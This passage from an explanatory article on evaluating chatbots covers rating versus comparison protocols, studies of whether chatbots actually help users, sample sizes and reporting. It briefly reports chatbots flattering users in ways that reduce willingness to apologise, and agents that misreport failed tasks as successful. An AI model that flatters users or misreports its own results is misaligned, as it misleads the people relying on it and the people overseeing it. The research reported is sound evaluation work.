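The same people then rated both lines on six measures. Lu and colleagues report that average ratings did not differ significantly on five of them, including overall quality, which seems to contradict the preferences. But their analysis lets the gap between the two lines' ratings change from turn to turn, and in such an analysis the figure they cite is normally the gap at the start of the conversation, not the average. If that is the case here, the language model's lines start level in overall quality and fall 0.029 points further behind each turn on a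 five-point scale, which puts them about a third of a point behind by turn 12 and two thirds by turn 23. The ratings would then agree with the preferences.

### Good and bad reference systems

Audio engineers have long used fixed references at both ends of a scale. In a MUSHRA test ("multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor"), a listener hears several versions of the same ten-second clip and rates each from 0 to 100, with labels from "bad" to "excellent". AudioLabs Erlangen's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation* says the test aims both to rank the systems and to obtain absolute numbers. The listener can play the original recording, which defines the best possible quality. The versions to be rated include an unlabelled copy of the original and two copies muffled by filtering out the high frequencies.

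The hidden copies also help identify poor listeners. The test's standard is *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), published by the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency. It excludes anyone who rates the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of clips, or anyone who rates the better of the two muffled copies above 90 on more than 15% of clips.

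With references at both ends, researchers can correct for strict and lenient judges without losing the level, as standardization does. They calculate how far a system has come from the bad reference to the good one:

(system − bad) / (good − bad)

Suppose one judge gives the bad reference 10, the good one 90 and a chatbot 58, while another judge, who avoids the ends of the scale, gives them 20, 60 and 44. Both judges place the chatbot 60% of the way from the bad reference to the good one. But this figure depends on the references. If the first judge had seen a weaker good reference and given it 70, the same chatbot would have been 80% of the way. ITU warns that the choice of anchors can significantly affect the results.

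When the task is to reproduce a recording, as in audio compression, the original is a natural maximum. It is a less natural maximum for synthetic speech, because a sentence can be read well in more than one way. Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking MUSHRA*, tested three speech systems in Hindi and Tamil, with human recordings as the reference. They also ran blind comparisons in which listeners scored each system against the recording from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better).

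| | Hindi, MUSHRA | Hindi, blind comparison | Tamil, MUSHRA | Tamil, blind comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 84 | | 85 | |
| StyleTTS2 | 67 | −0.11 | 71 | +0.24 |
| VITS | 68 | −0.10 | 66 | −0.57 |
| FastSpeech2 | 64 | −0.66 | 65 | −0.60 |
| Low anchor | 71 | | 20 | |

In Tamil, listeners slightly preferred StyleTTS2 to the human recording when they didn't know which was which, but rated it 14 points lower in the MUSHRA test. Varadhan and colleagues think that listeners who know which recording is the reference mark down speech that differs from it, even if it sounds just as natural, so they propose leaving the human recording unlabelled. The researchers also used a different low anchor for each language. The Hindi anchor should have marked the bottom of the scale, but it scored higher than all three systems.

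Chatbots' answers vary even more than readings of a sentence. If the reference answer recommends boiling an egg for six minutes and cooling it under the cold tap, a judge who treats it as perfect may mark down an equally good answer that recommends iced water instead. A bad reference is easier to construct, since anyone would agree that a chatbot that replies with random lines is bad. But it marks only the bottom of the scale, so beating it shows very little about how good a chatbot is.

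### Collecting ratings and comparisons together

Judges can also rate and compare in a single step. In *RankME* (Novikova and colleagues, 2018), a worker sees several systems' outputs side by side, along with a reference sentence that has a number attached. The worker scores each output in proportion to the reference, so an output that seems twice as good gets twice the number. The scores rank the outputs and also show how each compares with the reference.

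Novikova and colleagues tried this on three systems that turn a list of facts into a sentence. Three workers judged each of 100 outputs per system. The table shows how well the workers agreed, with 1 as perfect agreement, when they judged one quality at a time:

| Method | Naturalness | Informativeness | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-point Likert scale | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.41 |
| Number relative to a reference, one output at a time | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
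| RankME | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

RankME did best on all three qualities, but the layout of the task mattered at least as much as the method. When workers using RankME judged all three on one screen, their agreement on overall quality fell from 0.68 to 0.10.

The numbers added nothing to the ranking, because the researchers got the same order for every quality when they reduced the numbers to wins, losses and ties and ran them through TrueSkill, the model that WMT used. The numbers could also show how good each system is in absolute terms, if somebody knows how good the reference is. In practice, people have used the method mainly to rank. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) applied it to 20 competing systems and a baseline, and gives as one reason that the method explores relative ranking instead of assessing each system directly. It is also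 unclear what "twice as good" means for a sentence, and Santhanam and Shaikh suspected that workers stay close to the number they are given.

Another approach is to collect ratings and comparisons separately and combine them in one statistical model. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, do this by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item. If item *a* has the score θₐ and the imaginary one θ₀, then

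- the probability of a comparison result *r* between *a* and *b* is proportional to *f*(*r*) × exp(*r*(θₐ − θ_b))
- the probability of a rating *t* for *a* is proportional to *g*(*t*) × exp(*t*(θₐ − θ₀))

Positive ratings are favourable and negative ratings are unfavourable. The function *g* describes how often each rating occurs for an item exactly at the threshold, and *f* does the same for comparisons of two equally good items. If the only ratings are yes and no, the second line is the *s*₀ formula in different units. A computer estimates the threshold θ₀ along with the other scores, so nobody has to set it in advance. Fageot and colleagues also prove that raising one of an item's ratings can never reduce the item's estimated lead over the threshold.

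They tested the model on simulated judgements of 100 items. When ratings and comparisons cost the same and the computer chose items at random, comparisons alone did slightly better than a mixture of the two. The mixture did better when a comparison cost three or eight times as much as a rating and mistakes about the best items counted most. In those tests, the simulated judges rated items first, which identified the poor ones, and most of the comparisons were then used to separate the items with high ratings.

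In the most favourable case, the estimated scores correlated at about 0.6 with the true ones when the whole budget went to ratings alone or comparisons alone, and at over 0.9 when it was split between them. The exact split hardly mattered, as long as each received at least 10% of the budget. But that budget was enough for 1,000 ratings per item, far more than most chatbot evaluators can afford.

The simulations can't show whether the combined model works for people, because the simulated judges used the same scores to rate and to compare. Liu and colleagues' results from human workers give some reason to doubt this shared-scale assumption. The simulations also tested how well the model recovered the items' scores, not how accurately it located θ₀. A researcher who wants to know what share of a chatbot's answers is acceptable should therefore check the model's prediction against separate ratings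 of several chatbots by judges who see one answer at a time.

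## Does a high rating mean that a system helps its users?

A chatbot's advice on soft-boiling an egg can succeed in three ways: an expert judges it useful, the cook feels helped, or the yolk turns out soft. Ratings and comparisons record the expert's opinion or the cook's feeling, but not how the egg turned out. To learn whether a chatbot helps, researchers have to measure what people do or know after using it, and compare the results with those of people who relied on something else.

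### Good answers, poor decisions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read medical scenarios, such as a student's sudden and severe headache. They named the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right choice for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

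When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and made the right choice 56.3% of the time. People using the same models managed less than 34.5% and 44.2%. Their choices were no better than the control group's, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage:

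| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss came from users leaving out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message lacked part of the necessary information. Users also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. Only 34.0% of the conditions that the models suggested were right, and the share was only slightly higher in users' final lists, at 38.7%.

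An expert who rated the answers the models gave on their own would have found a relevant condition nearly every time, compared with about two times in three for an expert who rated the conversations. Neither expert would have known how rarely such a condition figured in the user's decision.

Users' opinions were not a reliable guide either. Bean and colleagues found that after the task, GPT-4o's users were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, but users of the other two models were not. GPT-4o's users had done no better on the task than the control group. Willingness to recommend is a rough measure of satisfaction, because the question was about language models in general. Participants' confidence was slightly more informative, since it tended to be higher when they had chosen correctly.

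The participants were acting out an illness, and much stronger models have replaced the three from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a high score on the full scenarios would not show whether they are.

Other groups of users have benefited. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomized trial with 68 students. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students probably know better than the public which symptoms to mention. But users can benefit on average and still be harmed in particular cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians used a model without knowing that some of its answers or citations were wrong. Their accuracy improved overall,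 but they also relied on the model when they should not have.

### Flattering answers

In Bean and colleagues' study, the chatbots were not helping, but people's opinions of them did not show this. People can also favour the chatbot that has the worse effect. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with or flatter their users.

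In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict taken from Reddit, where the community had judged the person who posted it to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the other experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how the flattering version changed participants' answers, in points on scales from 1 to 7:

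| | Imagined conflict, style of reply also varied | Imagined conflict, stated author also varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

A developer who chose between the two versions by quality ratings or by how many users meant to return would choose the flattering one by either measure. Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. In it, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

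Ratings also changed when a reply's effect on participants' judgement stayed about the same. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the reply's quality 0.64 points higher when they believed a person had written it, but the reply influenced their view of the conflict by about the same amount either way.

The evidence of harm is stronger for the imagined conflicts than for the real ones discussed in the live chats. An apology is a good outcome only if the person was at fault, and no outsider had judged who was at fault in the real conflicts. The experiments also had no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues (2025 preprint) instructed one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the difference may therefore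 come from criticism making people doubt themselves, not from flattery making them overconfident.

Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so it is unclear which kind they would have preferred in a pairwise comparison. Seeing a critical reply next to a flattering one might make the flattery obvious, or it might let people choose the reply they wanted to hear.

### Satisfaction and task success

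Researchers were measuring task success separately from user satisfaction long before large language models. *PARADISE* (Walker, Litman and colleagues, 1997) is a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems, such as an automated train enquiry service. It measures task success by whether the user and the system exchanged the right information, such as cities and times, using kappa (κ) to correct for chance agreement. It also measures what it calls costs, such as the number of utterances used to repair misunderstandings. A regression then finds the weights for success and costs that best predict users' satisfaction ratings.

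Walker and colleagues illustrate the method with invented data from 16 users of two systems, A and B. The regression gives

performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

where N standardizes each measure. A is more successful, with an average κ of 0.83 against 0.66 for B, but it needs 27 repair utterances per conversation and B needs only 10. A's success adds about 0.10 to its score and its repairs subtract about 0.54, so A scores −0.44 and B scores +0.44. Satisfaction also varies widely among users whose task succeeded completely. Ten of the 16 have a κ of 1, and their ratings run from 1 to 6.

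The framework measures success separately from users' ratings but uses those ratings to set how much weight success gets. If travellers rate the service before they discover that they have the wrong train, the regression will give success too little weight. *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that in later tests the framework could predict users' ratings but could not distinguish between groups of users.

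Recent work on customer service agents found no useful link between satisfaction and success. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) used simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and checked automatically whether the agent had done what the task required, mainly by inspecting the company's database. Three people who did not know the results read 150 of the conversations and rated satisfaction from 1 to 7. Of the conversations they rated 5 or higher, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of all 150, so a high rating gave no information about whether the task had succeeded. Their ratings of clarity and helpfulness were no more informative.

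These readers were judging conversations they had not taken part in, and the customer was a language model. A real customer would eventually notice that a refund had not arrived. The result is therefore stronger evidence against ratings of transcripts than against ratings from customers who know the outcome.

Bodhwani and colleagues had a language model rate a larger set of conversations, in which 40.2% of tasks had failed. When the model could see the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and had to consider whether the agent had solved the problem, 20.0% of the conversations it approved were failures. When it saw neither and rated how the conversation felt, 32.7% were. The questions and the evidence both differed, so either could explain the gap.

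The better-informed judge also ranked whole systems well. Its ranking of 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with their verified success. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, it preferred the less successful one 31% of the time.

*Putting HUMANS first* (2026) found a similar pattern in users' ratings of voice assistants. When the assistant had to operate other software, satisfaction correlated at 0.87 with the share of steps completed. But when two systems completed similar shares, the one that completed slightly less could still get the higher rating. One system completed 64.1% of the steps and averaged 4.27 out of 6 for satisfaction, while another completed 61.2% and averaged 4.43.

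Users may be satisfied with a failed task because they believe the system's report of the result. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different personas. Satisfaction with some failed tasks was higher when the agent misreported the result.

Task success can be too narrow a measure of help. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) examined 4,594 conversations in which a chatbot had completed a simulated user's task and found that 43.8% left at least one of the user's needs partly or wholly unmet. For example, a student might get a correct program but a wrong explanation of the step they wanted to understand. But results from simulated users need checking with real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants did.

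Expectations affect opinions too. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six models to use for three tasks, such as writing a message to an employer. Some participants read an accurate description of their model, while others read that it was a stronger or weaker one. The description affected their impressions of the model, and this effect shrank with use but did not disappear. The quality of their work depended on the real model, not the description.

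Morabito and colleagues also found that met expectations and growing confidence predicted how much impressions changed, but the quality of the work did not. Ratings may still be related to performance, since someone who expects a good model and gets one has no reason to change their mind. The researchers extend their conclusion to public leaderboards, but Arena voters do not know which models they are judging, so a model's reputation should influence them much less.

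### When the user's opinion is the outcome

For some uses, users can judge for themselves whether a system has helped them. If somebody talks to a chatbot for company, or wants a funnier birthday poem, their enjoyment is most of what the chatbot is for. An expert who called the poem bad would be giving a second opinion and wouldn't show that the user was wrong.

Emotional support is a less clear case, because users could rate a pleasant chatbot highly even if it didn't make them feel better. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that one session with a chatbot reduced users' distress. When asked whether they would recommend it, users gave an average of 7.92 out of 10, compared with 5.80 from a control group that only answered surveys. Both results are self-reported, but only the questions about distress measure what the chatbot was meant to change.

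A fitness coach is meant to get users to exercise more, but users can enjoy the coaching without doing so. In a pilot study for *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), participants found a coaching chatbot more enjoyable and satisfying when it did not express empathy. This result is a reason to ask users what they like, but it does not show how much they will exercise. According to the paper, participants may also give high ratings to please the experimenter.

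Frequent use is also an unreliable sign that a system helps its users. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) looks back on studies that had treated older adults' frequent use of voice assistants as a sign of success. Some of the heaviest users were unhappy because they were repeating requests that kept failing.

A user's rating is a reasonable substitute for a measured outcome when the user has seen the result and can judge it. A cook who rates a chatbot's advice on soft-boiling an egg at the end of the chat can judge only whether the advice sounded right, because they have not yet cut the egg open to see whether the yolk is soft. Even a rating given after cutting the egg open does not show that the chatbot made a difference, since the cook might have done as well with a cookbook.

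An expert's rating is more useful when mistakes are hard for users to see, as in the clinicians' ratings of medical answers. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study in which experts and non-experts judged whether ChatGPT's answers to people diagnosing themselves were correct, and the two groups agreed only 34% of the time. But an expert's rating predicts the outcome only if the user can act on the answer as it stands. A list of three possible causes of a headache takes much more interpretation than an answer like "six minutes." The expert may also be rating an answer to a fuller description than the user would have typed.

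Measuring outcomes for every new version of a chatbot would be slow. Bodhwani and colleagues suggest measuring them once on representative tasks to find out where a cheaper judge agrees with the measured outcomes, then relying on that judge only where it agrees. They recommend repeating the check whenever the system's configuration changes.

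## Which protocol suits which decision?

A developer can choose a protocol by writing down the claim that the decision depends on. They need a comparison to show that A is better than B, and a rating to show that A is good enough to release. The table covers five common decisions.

| Decision | Claim it depends on | Protocol | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two versions | A's answers are better than B's | Pairwise comparison on the same questions | Neither version is good enough, or judges reward style |
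| Release a chatbot | At least a stated share of its answers meet a criterion | Absolute rating against a pass criterion set in advance | The criterion leaves out something users need |
| Track progress across years | The new chatbot is better than the old one by today's standards | Ratings of both chatbots by the same raters at the same time | The developer has trained the new chatbot on the test questions |
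| Find what to repair | A particular fault occurs in a stated share of answers | Yes/no labels for each fault, plus written reasons | Nobody thought to list the fault |
| Rule out a rare serious failure | The failure occurs in less than a stated share of answers | Yes/no labels on many independent cases | There are too few cases, or they are unlike real use |

The best comparison for choosing between versions of a chatbot depends on how they differ. Smith and colleagues recommend comparing replies at each turn when one version is likely to say things that don't fit the conversation, and comparing whole conversations when the difference emerges only over several turns. They also tried combining one turn-level judgement with every five judgements of whole self-chats. The full BlenderBot's win rate was then 80% against the version with shorter replies, almost as high as with self-chats alone,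 but only 69% against the version without conversational training, far below the 93% for turn-level comparisons.

The right prompts also depend on the decision. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) recommends curated prompts for ranking systems on a small budget, and diverse, open-ended ones when the results should reflect real use. A shop comparing two versions of a chatbot could therefore use mostly awkward questions, such as how to return a damaged gift. Those questions would not show how often ordinary customers get a good answer, so the shop could not base a release decision on them.

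Tracking a chatbot's progress requires the current raters to judge the old version's answers too. Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers passed last year, and 78% of its successor's answers to the same questions pass this year. If this year's raters pass only 70% of last year's answers, they are stricter than last year's raters, and the successor is 8 points better rather than 2 points worse.

A developer deciding what to repair needs to know what went wrong, which votes and scores don't record. Yes/no labels count the faults that somebody has listed, and written reasons can reveal others. Smith and colleagues made workers explain their judgements. When workers compared BlenderBot with the version without conversational training, their reasons often included the words "flows", "personal" and "contradicts". A developer who saw "contradicts" could add a label for self-contradiction and count how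 often it happens.

### A plan for a customer-service chatbot

Suppose an online shop has three candidate chatbots, A, B and C, and can pay for 80 hours of judging. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing the fairness of language models, allows for 25 judgements an hour. At that rate the shop can afford 2,000 judgements, with each comparison counting as two because the judge reads two answers.

| Step | Judgements | Hours |
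|---|---|---|
| Compare the candidates, 130 times for each pair | 780 | 31 |
| Rate 1,070 fresh answers from the winner | 1,070 | 43 |
| Rate 150 of those answers a second time | 150 | 6 |

Before anyone judges an answer, the shop writes down its pass criterion and required pass rate, so that it can't lower the standard later for a chatbot it already likes. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024), the latest version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, distinguishes "correctness" criteria, for which one can state what makes an output fully right, from "goodness" criteria, for which one can only say which of two outputs is better. The shop needs a correctness criterion, such as "A customer who follows this answer will get what our policy promises." Suppose it requires 90% of answers to pass.

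Judges then compare the candidates on 390 real customer questions. If one candidate would beat another 60% of the time, 130 comparisons per pair, together with the indirect comparisons through the third candidate, give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Two candidates may well finish closer than that. The shop can then still choose the cheaper one, but *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* advises researchers to report such a result as underpowered, not as evidence that the systems are equal.

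If A wins, raters then see its answers to 1,070 questions not used in the comparison, one at a time, and mark each answer pass or fail.

The answers must be fresh because A may have won partly by luck. Suppose all three candidates would pass 85% of the time in the long run, and each answered 260 questions in the comparisons. If the shop rated those answers and picked the candidate with the highest pass rate, that rate would be about 1.9 points too high on average. Picking the winner by comparisons should cause a smaller error, but the shop would not know how much smaller. Asking A the same questions again would not solve this, since those questions may have happened to suit A. The raters should be fresh too, if possible, because Liu and colleagues found that people accept fewer replies when they see them next to others, and a customer sees only one.

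Customers can judge whether an answer is clear and polite, but many won't know whether it states the refund policy correctly. Experienced support staff, rather than the people who built the chatbot, should therefore do the rating. Smith and colleagues note that experts agree with one another more than crowdworkers do but are harder to recruit, and that neither group is necessarily the intended audience. The shop could then give A to a few customers and count how many have to get in touch again.

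The figure of 1,070 comes from the standard error of a pass rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the pass rate and *n* the number of independent answers. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large. It is widest when *p* is 50%, so a margin of 3 points at any pass rate requires

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.03)² ≈ 1,067

The University of Toronto's *Sample Size for Estimating a Proportion* shows that a margin of error of 1 point would require 9,604 answers, nine times as many as a margin of 3 points.

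Suppose 984 of A's 1,070 answers pass, or 92.0%. The margin is 1.6 points, so the true rate is probably between 90.3% and 93.6%, and A meets the requirement. With only 385 answers, the same pass rate would have a lower limit of 89.3%, and A would not qualify. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes this kind of rule for software that reads financial documents. The owner sets a maximum error rate, and the software qualifies only if the upper confidence limit on its error rate is no higher than that maximum. The rule gives developers a reason to collect enough ratings, because a small sample makes it harder to qualify.

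If A fails, the shop can repair it or turn to the runner-up, but either one needs its own fresh answers.

The shop could instead spend all 80 hours rating 666 answers from each candidate. It would learn all three pass rates, with margins of up to 3.8 points. However, pass/fail ratings barely distinguish two candidates whose answers nearly all pass, and the winner's measured pass rate would be slightly too high.

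According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), a language model's ratings can reduce the number of human ratings needed, even if the two agree only modestly. For example, if the model rated many thousands of answers and its ratings explained 30% of the variation in the staff's, about 750 staff ratings would be as informative as 1,070 alone. The method treats the human ratings as correct, so it doesn't help if the staff are wrong.

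### Ruling out rare serious failures

A pass rate of 92% is not good enough if some of the failures reveal another customer's address. The shop hopes to see no such failures, but if it sees none, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which is too low.

If a chatbot fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So if 300 cases produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. In general, if *n* cases produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

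*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this calculation to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a model. The hours in the table again assume 25 judgements an hour.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Hours of judging |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 120 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,200 |

If none of A's 1,070 answers reveals an address, the failure rate is probably below 0.28%. A shop with 10,000 conversations a month could still have up to 28 failures in that time. In a test of 300 cases, a single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

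For rare failures, supporting an absolute claim can take less work than supporting a relative one. Kaur calculates that if one model fails 1% of the time and another half as often, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 3,700 cases per model.

The limit applies only to the kind of case tested. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. On a measure of shared wording, prompts from the test sets scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real queries. The real queries were mostly ordinary, so the test prompts might still resemble real attacks. By contrast, the shop's random sample of customer questions shows how often ordinary customers would see another person's address, but not how often somebody could trick the chatbot into revealing one.

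The shop could hire a tester to try to get an address out of the chatbot. Kaur counts a whole attempt as one case, even if it takes a hundred messages, because each message depends on the replies to earlier ones. One attempt can still be strong evidence if the tester is good. Suppose the tester succeeds in 90% of attempts with a faulty chatbot and 10% with an acceptable one. A failed attempt is then nine times as likely with the acceptable chatbot as with the faulty one. To measure the 90%, the shop needs a chatbot it knows is faulty, such as a copy of A without its privacy rules.

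Raters can also miss failures. If they notice only half of them, 300 answers with no reported failures rule out a failure rate of 2% or more, rather than 1% or more. A second rater would help, because two raters who each independently miss half of the failures would together catch three quarters of them.

### Why several ratings of one answer are not independent cases

A second rating of an answer reduces the effect of raters' mistakes, but it doesn't test the chatbot again. Suppose a shop has five raters judge the same 60 answers from its chatbot, and they pass them all. The shop has 300 ratings but only 60 answers, so it can rule out a failure rate of 5%, but not 1%, as it could with 300 different answers. Counting repeated measurements of one thing as separate cases is called pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a test of language models' cultural values, recommends analysing results by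 item to avoid it.

For pass rates, a standard correction gives the approximate number of independent ratings that the data are worth:

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the total number of ratings, *m* the number of ratings per answer and ρ the correlation between ratings of the same answer. If ρ is 1, extra ratings of the same answer add no information. Suppose the shop's 1,070 ratings covered 214 answers, with five raters for each and a correlation of 0.6. They would be as informative as about 315 independent ratings, and the margin of error could be as wide as 5.5 points.

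Several answers to one question, or answers to closely related questions, cause the same problem. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled one test's standard error. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's published information on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 test prompts and reported that four prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Because it counted prompts rather than responses, readers can't calculate what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful, a figure closer to what users experience.

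Ratings by the same person are also related. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that studies need more judgements to reach significant results when the analysis allows for each rater's habits. If one lenient employee rated all of A's answers, having that employee rate more of them would not correct the leniency. The shop should therefore divide the work among several people and use the 150 ratings by a second person to check how much raters differ.

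### What a report must state

Published evaluations often omit what readers need to interpret them. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked 284 recent papers in which people judged long or open-ended texts written by language models for 20 details of the method. The median paper reported seven. Nearly all the papers named the qualities that people judged, but only about half included the instructions, 9% gave a standard error or similar statistic, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size.

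To tell a relative claim from an absolute one, readers need to know:

- the exact question. "Which answer is better?" supports only a relative claim, while "Does this answer state our policy correctly?" can support an absolute one.
- the labels on the scale, and what earns a pass.
- the raw scores, even if the researchers also standardize them.
- how many ties and rejections there were, and how the analysis counted them.
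- the opponents in each comparison, including their versions.
- who the raters were, what they knew about the subject and which other outputs they saw.
- where the prompts came from, how many were independent and whether any had helped to choose the system.

Belz and Thomson's datasheet covers much of this and includes a question about whether judges assessed outputs in absolute or relative terms. But researchers can answer "absolute" even when their results only rank the chatbots, as Ji and colleagues' standardized scores do.

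Belz and Thomson recommend that researchers ideally complete the datasheet and register it publicly before the experiment. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) also recommends filling in most of an earlier version of the datasheet beforehand, and *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) suggests using medical reporting checklists at the design stage.

Guidelines disagree about how much to report. Belz and Thomson want a long form with a separate section for each quality, and accept that this takes time. Mei and colleagues consider one paragraph a reasonable minimum. The shop's might read:

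> Six support staff compared answers from A, B and C on 390 customer questions, asking "Which answer would help this customer more?" A won 80 comparisons with B, lost 40 and tied 10. Against C, it won 84, lost 37 and tied 9. Five other staff rated A's answers to 1,070 new questions, chosen at random from September's enquiries, as pass or fail, asking "Would a customer who followed this answer get what our policy promises?" Of these answers, 984 passed (92.0%; 95% interval 90.3% to 93.6%). The raters agreed on 138 of the 150 answers that had two ratings.

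Researchers also differ on how much agreement between raters matters. Mei and colleagues include it in their 20 details but warn that it is not enough to show quality, since disagreement can come from unclear instructions or from real differences of opinion. Ji and colleagues consider agreement on single ratings less important for a slider, because random errors cancel out in the averages. That is reasonable for ranking chatbots, but the shop also needs to know whether its raters apply the pass criterion in the same way.

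Ji and colleagues' advice to label only the ends of a scale suits rankings better than pass rates, because a team that wants to know how many answers are correct has to define "correct" for its raters.
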